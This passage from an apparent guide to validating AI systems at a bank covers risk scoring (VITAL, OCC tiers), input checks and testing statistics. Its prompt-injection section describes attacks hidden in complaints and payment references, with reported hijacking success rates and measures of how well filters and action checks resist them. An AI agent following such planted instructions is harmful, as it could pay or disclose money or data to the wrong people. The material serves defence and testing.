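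A score below 5 is Low, 5 to just under 10 is Moderate, 10 to just under 20 is High, 20 to just under 35 is Very High, and anything above 35 is Critical.

*Floor rules* then set a minimum class for systems that affect patients. A system with a patient multiplier of 1.5 is at least High. One with a multiplier of 3 is at least Very High, and it is Critical if its base risk is 7 or more. Without these rules, a tool that only looks up information for use in direct patient care could score 1 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 and count as Low.

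One worked case is an AstraZeneca system that studies how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. A planning component breaks a research question into steps. Other components define the group of patients, query a database, run the statistics and write the report. The system can read the data but not change it. Its score is:

8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, High

The base is 8 because the system plans and carries out its own steps. People can reject or rerun its analyses, and it leaves a full record, so reversibility and transparency are both 1. Patient impact is 1.25 because the results could indirectly influence which drugs the company develops and how. The score is exactly on the boundary between Moderate and High.

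### Scoring the bank's two systems

Burugupalli and colleagues let other industries replace patient impact with a consequence that matters in their own field, as long as they redefine its levels and recalibrate the class thresholds. The invented bank uses customer impact, which it sets at 1.0 for no plausible effect, 1.25 for small losses it can put right, 1.5 for effects on whether someone can get an account or a loan, and 3.0 for serious and lasting harm such as the loss of a home. For its first attempt, it keeps the published thresholds.

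The drafting assistant has a base risk of 5 because it recommends a reply and staff decide what to send. They can discard a draft, so reversibility is 1. They can see the complaint and the policy but not why the model chose its words, which makes transparency 1.25. A mistake they miss could cost a customer a small sum, so customer impact is also 1.25:

5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 7.8, Moderate

The refund agent has a base risk of 7 because it makes payments within a preset limit. The bank can ask for a mistaken refund back, but the customer may have spent it. The log records every tool call without fully explaining why the agent settled on £35. If it wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses at most £200, because larger claims go to staff, and the bank can still pay later. All three multipliers are therefore 1.25:

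7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 13.7, High

A second assessor could reasonably disagree about the base, because the refund agent writes its own plan, which suits A8 better. Using A8 would make the score 15.6, which is still High. Even a base of 10 would raise it only to 19.5.

Customer impact is the only factor that could raise the agent's class by itself. With a customer-impact multiplier of 3.0, the agent would score 32.8, which is Very High, and the floor rule would then raise it to Critical. Without that multiplier, a system can score at most 10 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75, which is too low for Critical. The bank should therefore spend more time defining serious harm to a customer than debating whether to score the agent 7 or 8.

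Effective autonomy can also change the drafting assistant's class. Suppose the IT department gives the assistant a login that can send letters, to save staff some copying and pasting. Staff still read every letter, but the assistant could now send one if a control failed. Its base risk rises to 7 and its score to 10.9, which is High.

### What each class requires

VITAL's decision tree assigns each class a minimum set of evidence. The worked case for the Moderate class is another AstraZeneca system, which ranks hospitals and clinics as possible trial sites. Its score is 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9. Its validators set pass criteria in advance and test it on varied trial plans. They compare its rankings with past decisions and have experts assess the rankings. They also remove data, introduce contradictions, change the weight of each ranking criterion and review the steps behind a ranking.

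For the High-risk disease study, validators also repeat runs and reproduce the calculations. They plant malicious instructions, try to break out of the system's restricted environment, and make data sources unavailable. For higher-risk agents in general, Burugupalli and colleagues recommend human review, checks on tool calls, isolated credentials, limits on time and computing resources, logs that reveal tampering, and a way to stop a run.

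For the bank, that could mean the following:

| | Drafting assistant (Moderate) | Refund agent (High): all of that, plus |
|---|---|---|
| Controls before testing | List of approved policies; access by job role; record of prompt and model versions | Its own login with minimal permissions; time limits; tamper-evident logs; a way to stop it mid-run |
| Tests | Varied complaints; comparison with past replies; missing and contradictory information; expert grading | Repeated runs; planted instructions; failed or garbled tool responses; checks on tool calls and on hand-overs to staff |
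| Evidence to keep | Context of use; risk score with reasons; test plan and results; monitoring plan; changes that require re-validation | A full log of each run, including retrieved records, tool calls, errors and any guardrails that stepped in |

These are minimums. The bank should also do repeated runs for the drafting assistant, as Grant Thornton recommends.

### How far to trust the score

Burugupalli and colleagues describe the multipliers as illustrative. They chose the values to spread cases across the classes and did not derive them from failure data.

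The multiplication is also questionable. It assumes that a system at A10 is twice as risky as one at A5, but the ladder only ranks systems and does not measure the distance between them. If the developers had combined A1 and A2, retrieving and summarising, into one level, every level above would move down by one. The disease study would then score 7 × 1.25 = 8.75 and drop from High to Moderate, even though the study itself had not changed.

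Very different systems can also fall in the same class. A tool that only points out patterns, but whose effects are hard to reverse, hard to explain and relevant to patients' eligibility, scores 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 10.1. A system that rewrites its own decision rules, with every multiplier at 1, scores 10, so both are High. They may well deserve the same amount of testing, but they need different kinds, which the class alone doesn't show. Testers of the pattern tool should concentrate on whether its patterns are real and how doctors use them, while the self-changing system needs new tests each time its rules change.

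The ladder combines freedom to plan and power to act in a single scale, so the read-only disease study is at A8, one level above an agent that sends messages or issues refunds.

More fundamentally, some controls affect a score that is supposed to ignore them. The disease study gets the lowest multiplier for reversibility partly because people can review its results, and the lowest for transparency because it keeps a detailed record. Yet VITAL classes both human review and traceability as controls. The bank's scoring has the same weakness, because A5 by definition assumes that a person decides. The bank can reduce the problem by counting only what the system is technically unable to do. For example, an assistant without a login for sending letters cannot send one even if staff are careless.

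Burugupalli and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call the formula a decision aid and acknowledge that its factors may interact; for example, poor transparency may matter more when an action is hard to reverse. To address the arbitrary values, they say each organisation should calibrate the multipliers and thresholds.

They also tested how much the multiplier values matter. Slightly larger multipliers left all four worked cases in the same class. Reducing the multipliers from 1.25 and 1.5 to 1.1 and 1.25 moved three of the four down a class, and the disease study fell to 8.8, or Moderate. The same cases scored lowest and highest throughout. The method therefore seems better at identifying the extremes than at classifying systems that score near a boundary.

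With the smaller multipliers, the refund agent would score 7 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 9.3 and be rated Moderate, like the drafting assistant. A team that wanted less testing could choose smaller multipliers and call the change calibration. The bank should therefore set the multipliers before it scores any system and have someone outside the project approve them.

The floor rules, the other safeguard, prevent low autonomy from hiding a serious effect on patients. But they depend only on patient impact, so they would not have kept the refund agent in High. The bank could write its own floor rule that rates any system that can move money as High or above.

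There is no evidence yet that the classes lead to the right amount of testing. Burugupalli and colleagues present their four worked cases, two of them real AstraZeneca systems and two hypothetical, as demonstrations. They plan to evaluate VITAL over 12 to 18 months on three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. Possible measures include whether independent validators assign a system the same class and what share of a preset list of faults the tests detect. Those results would be much more informative than the demonstrations, although both companies helped develop the framework.

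### The OCC's tiers

US bank examiners have a way to classify risk without a formula. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, introduced a framework to help them evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework focuses on generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 had left out.

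It has 16 components, on subjects such as data governance, suppliers, testing and internal audit, grouped under six pillars. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes the pillars as follows:

- purpose: what the system has authority to do
- risk: what happens if its outputs or actions are wrong
- control: safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions
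- oversight: who monitors the system and who is accountable for it
- resilience: whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure
- assurance: evidence that the controls keep working

The framework also sorts uses into four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out with examples:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Critical | Acts directly with at least some autonomy; hard to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions |
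| 2, High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions; a person monitors and can intervene; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted lending decisions; messages to customers that an agent initiates |
| 3, Moderate | Supports decisions; a person must approve; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Document summaries for credit memos |
| 4, Low | No direct action; no customer or financial data; full human control | Internal productivity tools; general questions from staff |

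Examiners may consider reversibility, impact, autonomy, permissions and how traceable an output is, much as in VITAL. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) also lists data sensitivity and whether the system comes from an outside supplier, which VITAL's formula does not include. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier.

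Technical sophistication does not decide the tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. VITAL's formula gives the same result. If the refund agent followed simple rules that anyone could inspect, its transparency multiplier would fall to 1, but it would still score 10.9, compared with 7.8 for the drafting assistant.

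Permissions can matter more than the type of tool. General coding assistance is in Tier 4, but coding assistance for changes to a bank's internal code or data access is in Tier 2. This resembles the idea of effective autonomy, because the same product becomes riskier when it has more access.

VITAL tries to leave human oversight out of the initial score, while the OCC's tiers include it in the description of a use. The drafting assistant would probably be in Tier 3 because staff must approve each letter, although the personal details in complaints might justify Tier 2. If staff approved letters without reading them, Tier 3 would no longer be justified. Crowell & Moring advises that banks may need records of approvals and interventions to show that the oversight a risk assessment relies on actually takes place.

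The refund agent looks most like the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1, the highest of the OCC's four tiers, whereas VITAL puts it in the middle of five classes. Its £200 cap and the chance of recovering a payment support placing it in Tier 2. But Tier 2 assumes that a person actively monitors the system and can intervene, and the agent's context of use does not yet include such a person.

The bank cannot settle the matter by appealing to the OCC, because the framework creates no new requirements even for the US banks it covers, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Its tiers are still a useful check on a formula whose values the bank chose itself. One advantage of a score over a tier is that two assessors who disagree can see which number they disagree about. If one gives the refund agent a customer impact of 1.25 and the other gives it 3.0, they know to discuss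 how badly a wrong refund decision could hurt someone.

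## Checking what goes into the system

Once the bank has written the context of use and decided how much to test, it can start the validation cycle by checking the inputs. The customer's complaint is only one input, and different people can change each of the others.

| Input | Who can change it | Check before release | Check on every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The customer | Define what counts as complete and in scope | Account number present; within scope; no prohibited content |
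| Conversation history | The customer and the system itself | Decide how much history to include | Same customer, same complaint, no gaps |
| System instructions (the bank's standing orders to the model) | The bank's developers | Review the wording; lock the version | Approved version in use |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit the document store | Source register, access rights, document quality | On the register, in force, about the right fee |
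| Tool results | Other bank systems, and anyone whose words they store | Access rights; errors in a sample of records | Right customer, all fields present, plausible values |

Grant Thornton's input checks include completeness, relevance and prohibited content. The table adds *permission* (whether the system may use an input for this customer) and *provenance* (where the input came from and who could have altered it).

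### Before release and on every request

Before release, the bank compiles a *source register*, which lists every document store and database the system reads. For each one, it records the owner, who can edit it and when someone last reviewed it. The drafting assistant needs one entry, for the fee policy. The refund agent also needs entries for customer accounts, earlier complaints and the payment system. A tester then logs in with the system's credentials and tries to open records the system should not be able to read.

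Someone also has to read the documents. The store may hold both last year's fee policy and this year's, or a passage that makes no sense without the table on the previous page. Reading them is slow, but it finds faults that a filter would miss, because an outdated policy looks like a valid document.

The checks on each request have to be automatic and fast, and many are exact comparisons. For example, when the refund agent opens an account in step 2, ordinary software can compare the customer number in the result with the one on the complaint and stop the run if they differ. This catches the wrong-account error immediately and should almost never raise a false alarm.

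If the system still gives bad answers in testing, IMDA's component tests start with retrieval when the answers contain invented statements, and with the filters and system instructions when the system leaks data or fails on adversarial prompts.

### Prompt injection

Exact comparison cannot detect hostile text. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in an input, hoping the model will follow them. This can work because a language model processes its instructions and data as one continuous text, with nothing that reliably separates them.

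In a direct injection, the person using the system writes the instructions. For example, a customer might add to his complaint that the bank has already approved a £200 refund and that the system should pay it without looking anything up.

An indirect injection comes in material the system fetches later. Anyone who sends a customer a penny can write a few words in the payment reference, and the refund agent will read them when it opens the account. The drafting assistant is less exposed because it fetches only the bank's own policy.

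### How often injections succeed

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the term *agent hijacking* for indirect injections that make an agent take harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments that includes a bank. Each test gives the agent a legitimate task and plants a malicious instruction in data the agent will read while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

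The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some tasks to develop them and others to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

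CAISI has since helped to analyse a much larger test on newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

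These rates aren't directly comparable with the 81%, even though they look far better. The 81% is for one finished attack, and the competition's rates also include the failed drafts that led up to a working one. The number of scenarios in which somebody eventually succeeded is more informative. It was 13 of 37 against Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. But even a low rate matters when there are many attempts. If the bank received 20 attempts a week, each with a 0.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about one week in ten.

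*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, tested 19 models on longer tasks on a simulated computer. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, because it often treated the planted instruction as a preliminary step and did both. Checking only whether the agent had completed the user's task would not have revealed these attacks.

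Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the program around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, keeping the model and task the same, only 22% worked again. The bank therefore can't rely on a published figure for its language model and has to test attacks on its own agent. It should also report the results separately for each kind of harm, since a low success rate for attacks that produce rude letters could bring down the average and hide a high rate for attacks that send payments to strangers.

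### What filters catch

The obvious defence is a filter, usually a smaller model that reads each text before the main model does and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction. Some published results are almost perfect. For example, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a filter that checked tool results caught 99.53% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with no false alarms.

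Such figures may not hold against an attacker who adapts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences with AgentDojo's fixed attack, and then with attacks that a language model repeatedly rewrote based on which versions succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, rewriting raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% against a filter called PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another called DataFilter. A detection rate measured on fixed attacks is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate of the rate in use.

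Filters built for chat also perform poorly on the content agents read. On a set of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, Nguyen and colleagues found that two widely used guard models reduced the attack success rate only from 58.2% to about 44%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the bank nevertheless has a good filter, which detects 95% of bad complaints and raises a false alarm on 2% of genuine ones. Of the 2,000 complaints a week, 1% are hostile or out of scope:

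| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile or out of scope | 20 | 19 |
| Genuine | 1,980 | about 40 |
| Total | 2,000 | about 59 |

Only 19 of the 59 flags, about a third, are correct. The filter is accurate, but genuine complaints outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. Staff can manage to review 59 flagged complaints a week, but if the software rejects them automatically, the bank turns away 40 customers a week who did nothing wrong.

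Real detectors can be much worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that classify an agent's whole trajectory. One scored well on a standard measure of how reliably a detector ranks attacks above harmless runs. But when 2% of runs were attacks and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

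The result also depends on which harmless cases the testers choose. That detector's alerts were right 11.7% of the time when the harmless cases were ordinary runs, but only 3.9% of the time when they were all hard to tell from attacks.

A poor choice of test sessions can hide a fault. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for corrupted entries in an agent's stored memory. The detector's false-alarm rate was first measured on sessions that attackers had tampered with but failed to exploit. On ordinary sessions, it raised false alarms about 40% of the time, because it flagged any session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending a message. The refund agent looks up earlier complaints before it writes to any customer, so a similar detector could flag almost every run.

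### Inputs that arrive during the run

The drafting assistant's inputs are all there before the model starts to write. The refund agent keeps receiving new ones with every tool call. If the bank runs the same filter at each of the eight steps, and false alarms at different steps are independent, the chance that a clean run gets through without one is 0.98 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

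The filter interrupts about 15% of clean runs, or roughly 295 a week. It still catches only about 19 bad complaints, so about 6% of the interrupted runs contain one. To get back to interrupting 2% of clean runs, the bank would need a filter with a false-alarm rate of about 0.25% per step.

Alarms at different steps may not be independent. If the same odd feature of an account set off the filter at every step, the filter would interrupt only 2% of runs, because the alarms would all fall on the same ones. If no run ever had two alarms, it would interrupt 16%.

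*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) has real figures for harmless tool results on AgentDojo:

| Filter | Results flagged | Tasks it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's tasks take about 3.5 steps on average. If false alarms were independent from step to step, Wolf Defender would stop about 3% of tasks and ProtectAI v2 about 71%, which is close to the measured values. PIGuard would stop about 70%, which is more than measured, so its false alarms probably cluster in certain tasks.

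ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails. A supplier could truthfully quote those rates to the bank, but the bank couldn't tell from them how the filter behaves on account records. The bank has to measure false alarms on the results its own tools return.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a defence with several layers had a false alarm rate of 5.7% on harmless retrieved text. Most of the false alarms occurred where the text contained language that resembled instructions. A fee policy consists largely of such language ("refund the second charge if both fall on the same day").

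Li and colleagues built this difficulty into 60 tasks, each containing at least one helpful instruction the agent must follow. An agent running on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defence, 10% with PIGuard, and none with ProtectAI's filter. Attacks rarely succeeded against either filter, but only because the agents could hardly do anything.

The bank must also decide what happens after a filter flags something. A third filter, PromptGuard2, had little effect on clean runs but cut task completion from 60% to 21% under attack, because the software threw away the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed. Stopping the run and passing the complaint to staff would be safer.

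### Defences that do not rely on spotting the attack

*Least privilege* means giving a system only the access its task requires. A CAISI request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists it among the measures organisations already take to secure agents. If the payment tool can send money only to the complaining customer's account, a planted payment reference cannot divert a refund, whatever the model outputs. Permissions protect much less against the customer. If he persuades the agent to pay him £200 he isn't owed, the permissions allow the payment because it goes to his own account and is within the cap.

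Tight permissions can also stop an agent from doing its job. Li and colleagues tested a method that selects the tools for each task at the start. On GPT-4o, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38% to 4%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 8%, because it removed tools the agent needed later. This would probably be less of a problem for the refund agent, which needs the same few tools for almost every complaint.

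Another remedy is to *mark untrusted content*. The software puts labels around everything that comes from outside and may also tell the model never to follow instructions found there. On the especially vulnerable tasks, Nguyen and colleagues found that labels reduced the attacks' success rate from 58.2% to 25.7%, and explicit warnings reduced it to 14.3%. The warnings made some models better at their tasks and others worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, marking reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o only from 38% to 28%, but did not reduce the number of tasks completed. Marking takes little enough effort that the bank should do it, though its success still depends on the model that the attacker is trying to fool.

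The third remedy is to check actions instead of text. A separate program checks each tool call against fixed rules, however persuasive the complaint. Before the £35 payment, it could confirm that the account belongs to the customer, that the record shows two identical fees and that the bank has not already refunded one. These rules would also block the £200 payment that a customer talks the agent into making.

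The evidence favours this approach, but it can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Ma and colleagues tested three defences that restrict an agent's actions and found that no more than 11% of attacks succeeded for any type of request, even when the attacks adapted. Two of the three lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. But in tests by Li and colleagues, one of those two, Progent, reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to 7%.

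Progent sets the agent's tool permissions during the run. The newer tasks offer about 33 tools on average, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and Li and colleagues found that Progent had difficulty setting the right permissions for so many. Its mistakes accumulated over long runs until it had blocked almost every useful tool. The refund agent should largely avoid this problem because it needs only a few tools and the bank can write the rules for them in advance.

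Filters look weakest for the kind of work the refund agent does. Ma and colleagues found that, with PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, 17% of adaptive attacks succeeded when the user's request spelled out the whole task, compared with 54% when the request left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An instruction to resolve a complaint is closer to the to-do list, because the right action depends on what the customer wrote. The bank can reduce this risk by making the agent choose from a short list of actions, such as refunding a duplicate fee, declining or passing the complaint on.

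Action checks may still be breakable. In *AutoDojo*, the attacker learned only whether each attack had succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposed a harder test in which the attacker knows the rules, as a former employee of the bank might. At that point, the paper said, the strength of action checks against such an attacker was still unknown.

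Action checks also let the bank run its text filter on fewer inputs. An account balance cannot contain an instruction, so the filter needs to read only what people outside the bank can write, namely the complaint, the payment references and the earlier complaints. This reduces the number of readings per run from eight to three. If 2% of readings cause a false alarm, the share of clean runs interrupted falls from 15% to about 6%.

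The bank can finish every input check for the drafting assistant before the model generates any text. It has to repeat some of these checks for the refund agent in steps 2 to 4, and the check most likely to stop a wrong payment is the one on the agent's payment order in step 6.

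## Testing behaviour over repeated runs

With the input checks in place, the bank can test how its systems handle the inputs they accept. One good reply to the £35 complaint proves little, because the next may be worse. Testers therefore run many cases, some of them several times. They count the failures and work out how high the true failure rate could still be. The core tests are the same for both systems.

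### Building the test set

The bank needs to test the system on a random sample of recent complaints to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use, and on difficult cases, which staff write or pick on purpose, to find out how it fails. It should report the two sets of results separately. If testers pool them, the failure rate depends mostly on how many difficult cases they happened to include.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It recommends that subject experts help write them and that they imitate different kinds of user, including novices and people with bad intentions. A team with too few real cases can generate variations on the ones it has. The bank receives 2,000 complaints a week, so it should need synthetic cases only for rare or hostile requests.

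Developers shouldn't see all the test cases. If they adjust the system's instructions until every test passes, the instructions may work for those cases and few others. Model suppliers create the same problem when their training data includes published tests. Scale AI, a company that builds datasets and tests, therefore withheld the 600 chemistry questions in its DualChem benchmark, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The bank's validators can likewise withhold some complaints from the developers.

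Each run also has to use the same randomness setting as in live use and have no memory of earlier runs. If the software saves time by returning a stored answer, five runs provide only one independent result.

### The six core tests

| Test | Cases | Stress condition | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Real complaints, each with the documents that settle it | Remove the relevant passage of the policy | The reply states a fact that its sources do not support |
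| Reasoning gaps | Pairs of complaints that differ in one fact | Change a decisive fact, then an irrelevant one | The decision ignores the decisive fact or follows the irrelevant one, or the stated reason does not support it |
| Contradictions between runs | Complaints with one correct decision | Repeat the complaint unchanged, then reworded | Two runs reach different decisions or sums |
| Refusal when evidence is missing | Complete complaints, each with an incomplete copy | Leave out the account number, or supply records that disagree | The system decides the incomplete case, or refuses the complete one |
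| Disclosure of confidential data | Invented secrets, planted wherever the system can read | Ask directly, then indirectly or under a false identity | Any part of a secret reaches someone with no right to it |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | Attacks sorted by technique and goal | Repeat the attack, reword it, spread it over several messages | The attacker reaches the goal in any attempt |

For *unsupported claims*, the bank should count the letters that contain at least one, not the individual claims, because one false claim is enough to mislead a customer. If each letter contains ten factual claims and each claim has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, about 5% of letters contain at least one unsupported claim, so a supplier could truthfully quote either figure.

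Removing the policy can also reveal a fault that a correct answer hides. IMDA notes that an application may answer correctly even though it retrieved irrelevant documents. Suppose the drafting assistant still states the correct overdraft fee when neither the policy nor the complaint mentions it. The figure must have come from the model's training or a guess, and the assistant may keep quoting it after the bank changes the fee.

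Testers look for *reasoning gaps* with sensitivity analysis, which validators previously used on credit scorecards. A customer charged the same fee twice on one day should get a refund. If testers move one fee to the following month, it is no longer a duplicate and the system should not give a refund. If they only make the customer sound angrier, the decision should not change. Because answers vary between runs even when the input stays the same, testers compare refund rates. Refunds in 19 of 20 runs with the duplicate and 1 of 20 without it would be reassuring, but 19 of 20 with it and 12 of 20 without it would show that the system largely ignores the dates.

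Only differences in substance count as *contradictions*, so software can extract the decision and the sum from each reply and ignore the wording. If a system grants a refund in 90% of runs, 18% of pairs of runs will have different decisions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A system can also be consistent but wrong, for example if it wrongly refuses the refund every time. IMDA also separates consistency over similar runs from *robustness*, which is dependable behaviour when the spelling, phrasing or format changes. A system can be consistent without being robust if it gives the same answer in 20 runs of one wording, but changes its answer in all 20 runs of another.

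Tests of refusal produce two failure rates, one for deciding without evidence and one for refusing despite having it. Testers should report both, since a developer can easily improve one by making the other worse. They should also grade what the system does and give no credit for noticing a problem. For example, a letter that points out that the account number is missing but still promises the refund should count as a failure. FedScoop reports that when Scale AI ran about 30 models on DualChem, the models answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

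*Confidential data* can leak even from the drafting assistant, which has access to very little. A complaint may contain a former husband's account number, and the bank may want to keep its system instructions private. The refund agent could leak more because it can also read accounts and earlier complaints. Testers can plant an invented customer with distinctive details and have software search every output for those details. An exact search will miss an account number written out in words, so someone should also read a sample of the outputs.

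Testers need *adversarial prompts* that cover many kinds of attack. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft taxonomy from November, focuses on attacks on agentic systems and classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. IMDA points to public collections such as Microsoft's BIPIA, a set of indirect prompt injections, but warns that testers may have to adapt them. Fixed collections also suit single messages better than long conversations. IMDA therefore recommends adding *red teaming*, in which people or programs probe the system and adjust their approach to its replies.

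### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the drafting assistant produces 300 letters without an unsupported claim. It could still have a fault that happened not to appear. If the assistant fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a slightly less than 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. After 300 clean runs, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The 95% describes the method, which would pass a system with a 1% failure rate at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 1%.

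To find the bound for any number of clean runs, testers solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If 50 prompts produce no failures, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above about 6%. With 200 prompts, it excludes rates above 1.5%. The sample sizes IMDA suggests are reasonable for covering a topic but too small to show that a fault is rare.

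A failure rate of 1% would affect 20 complaints a week at the bank. That may be acceptable if the failures are clumsy explanations, but it is far too many if they disclose another customer's data. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

IMDA says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each kind of risk. That looks much too low. If the runs are independent, 10,000 of them have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and raising that chance to 99.99% takes about 92,000 runs. The higher number strengthens IMDA's point that brute-force testing may be impractical for such rare faults. The bank would do better to remove the system's access to the data.

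Demanding zero failures is also hard on good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 runs cleanly. The bank can make the test fairer by allowing some failures in a larger number of runs. Each of these plans supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence:

| Failures the plan allows | Independent runs | Chance that a system with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
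|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% |
| 1 | 475 | 31% |
| 4 | 915 | 52% |

Testers have to choose a plan before they start. If they add 175 runs and apply the second row whenever they see one failure in the first 300, a system with a 1% failure rate has two chances to pass, and passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

### Why repeats count for less

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If testers run each of 60 complaints five times, they have 300 runs but only 60 different complaints. If the model mishandles a complaint about a foreign-currency fee once, it will probably do so again. The other four runs therefore add some information, but less than four new complaints would.

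Survey statisticians handle the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They use the correlation ρ (rho), which here measures how alike the results are for one prompt. At 0 the repeated runs are as good as new prompts, and at 1 all runs of a prompt turn out the same. With k runs per prompt, the *design effect* is the factor by which the correlation shrinks the sample:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

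For five runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 300 runs are worth about 100 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3%. Other ways to spend 300 runs, with the same correlation, come out like this:

| Prompts × runs each | Design effect | Effective sample | Bound after zero failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 100 × 3 | 2 | 150 | 2% |
| 60 × 5 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
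| 30 × 10 | 5.5 | 55 | about 5% |

The formula is meant for averages, so the bounds are approximate. The beta-binomial, a more detailed model of clustered failures, gives a bound of about 2.2% for 60 prompts run five times, so the 3% bound is somewhat cautious if the correlation is 0.5.

The bank can't estimate the correlation from 300 clean runs, because every result is the same. It has to use earlier tests that produced failures. Without such tests, it should assume a correlation of 1 and treat the 300 runs as 60, which gives a bound of about 5%.

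The bank should therefore run 300 different complaints once each to put an upper bound on the failure rate. It still needs repeats to find contradictions, so it could run 60 of those complaints four more times each, for a total of 540 runs.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.1⁵), but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five (0.9⁵). Evaluators often call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of tries. The names are easy to confuse, and a supplier who quotes pass@k can make an unreliable system look almost perfect.

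Success at least once is the right measure when somebody picks the best result. If the drafting assistant offered staff five drafts of each letter, one good draft would be enough, as long as staff could recognise it. The measure also suits attacks, where success means that the attacker succeeds, because a fraudster can keep trying until something works.

Success on every try is a suitable measure for the refund agent, because nobody selects among its decisions and five customers with the same complaint should all get the same correct answer. To forecast how many of the 2,000 weekly complaints the agent will get wrong, the bank needs only the average success rate over single runs.

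Together, the measures reveal what kind of fault a system has. Imagine two systems that both succeed 90% of the time:

| | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every complaint | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of complaints, never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

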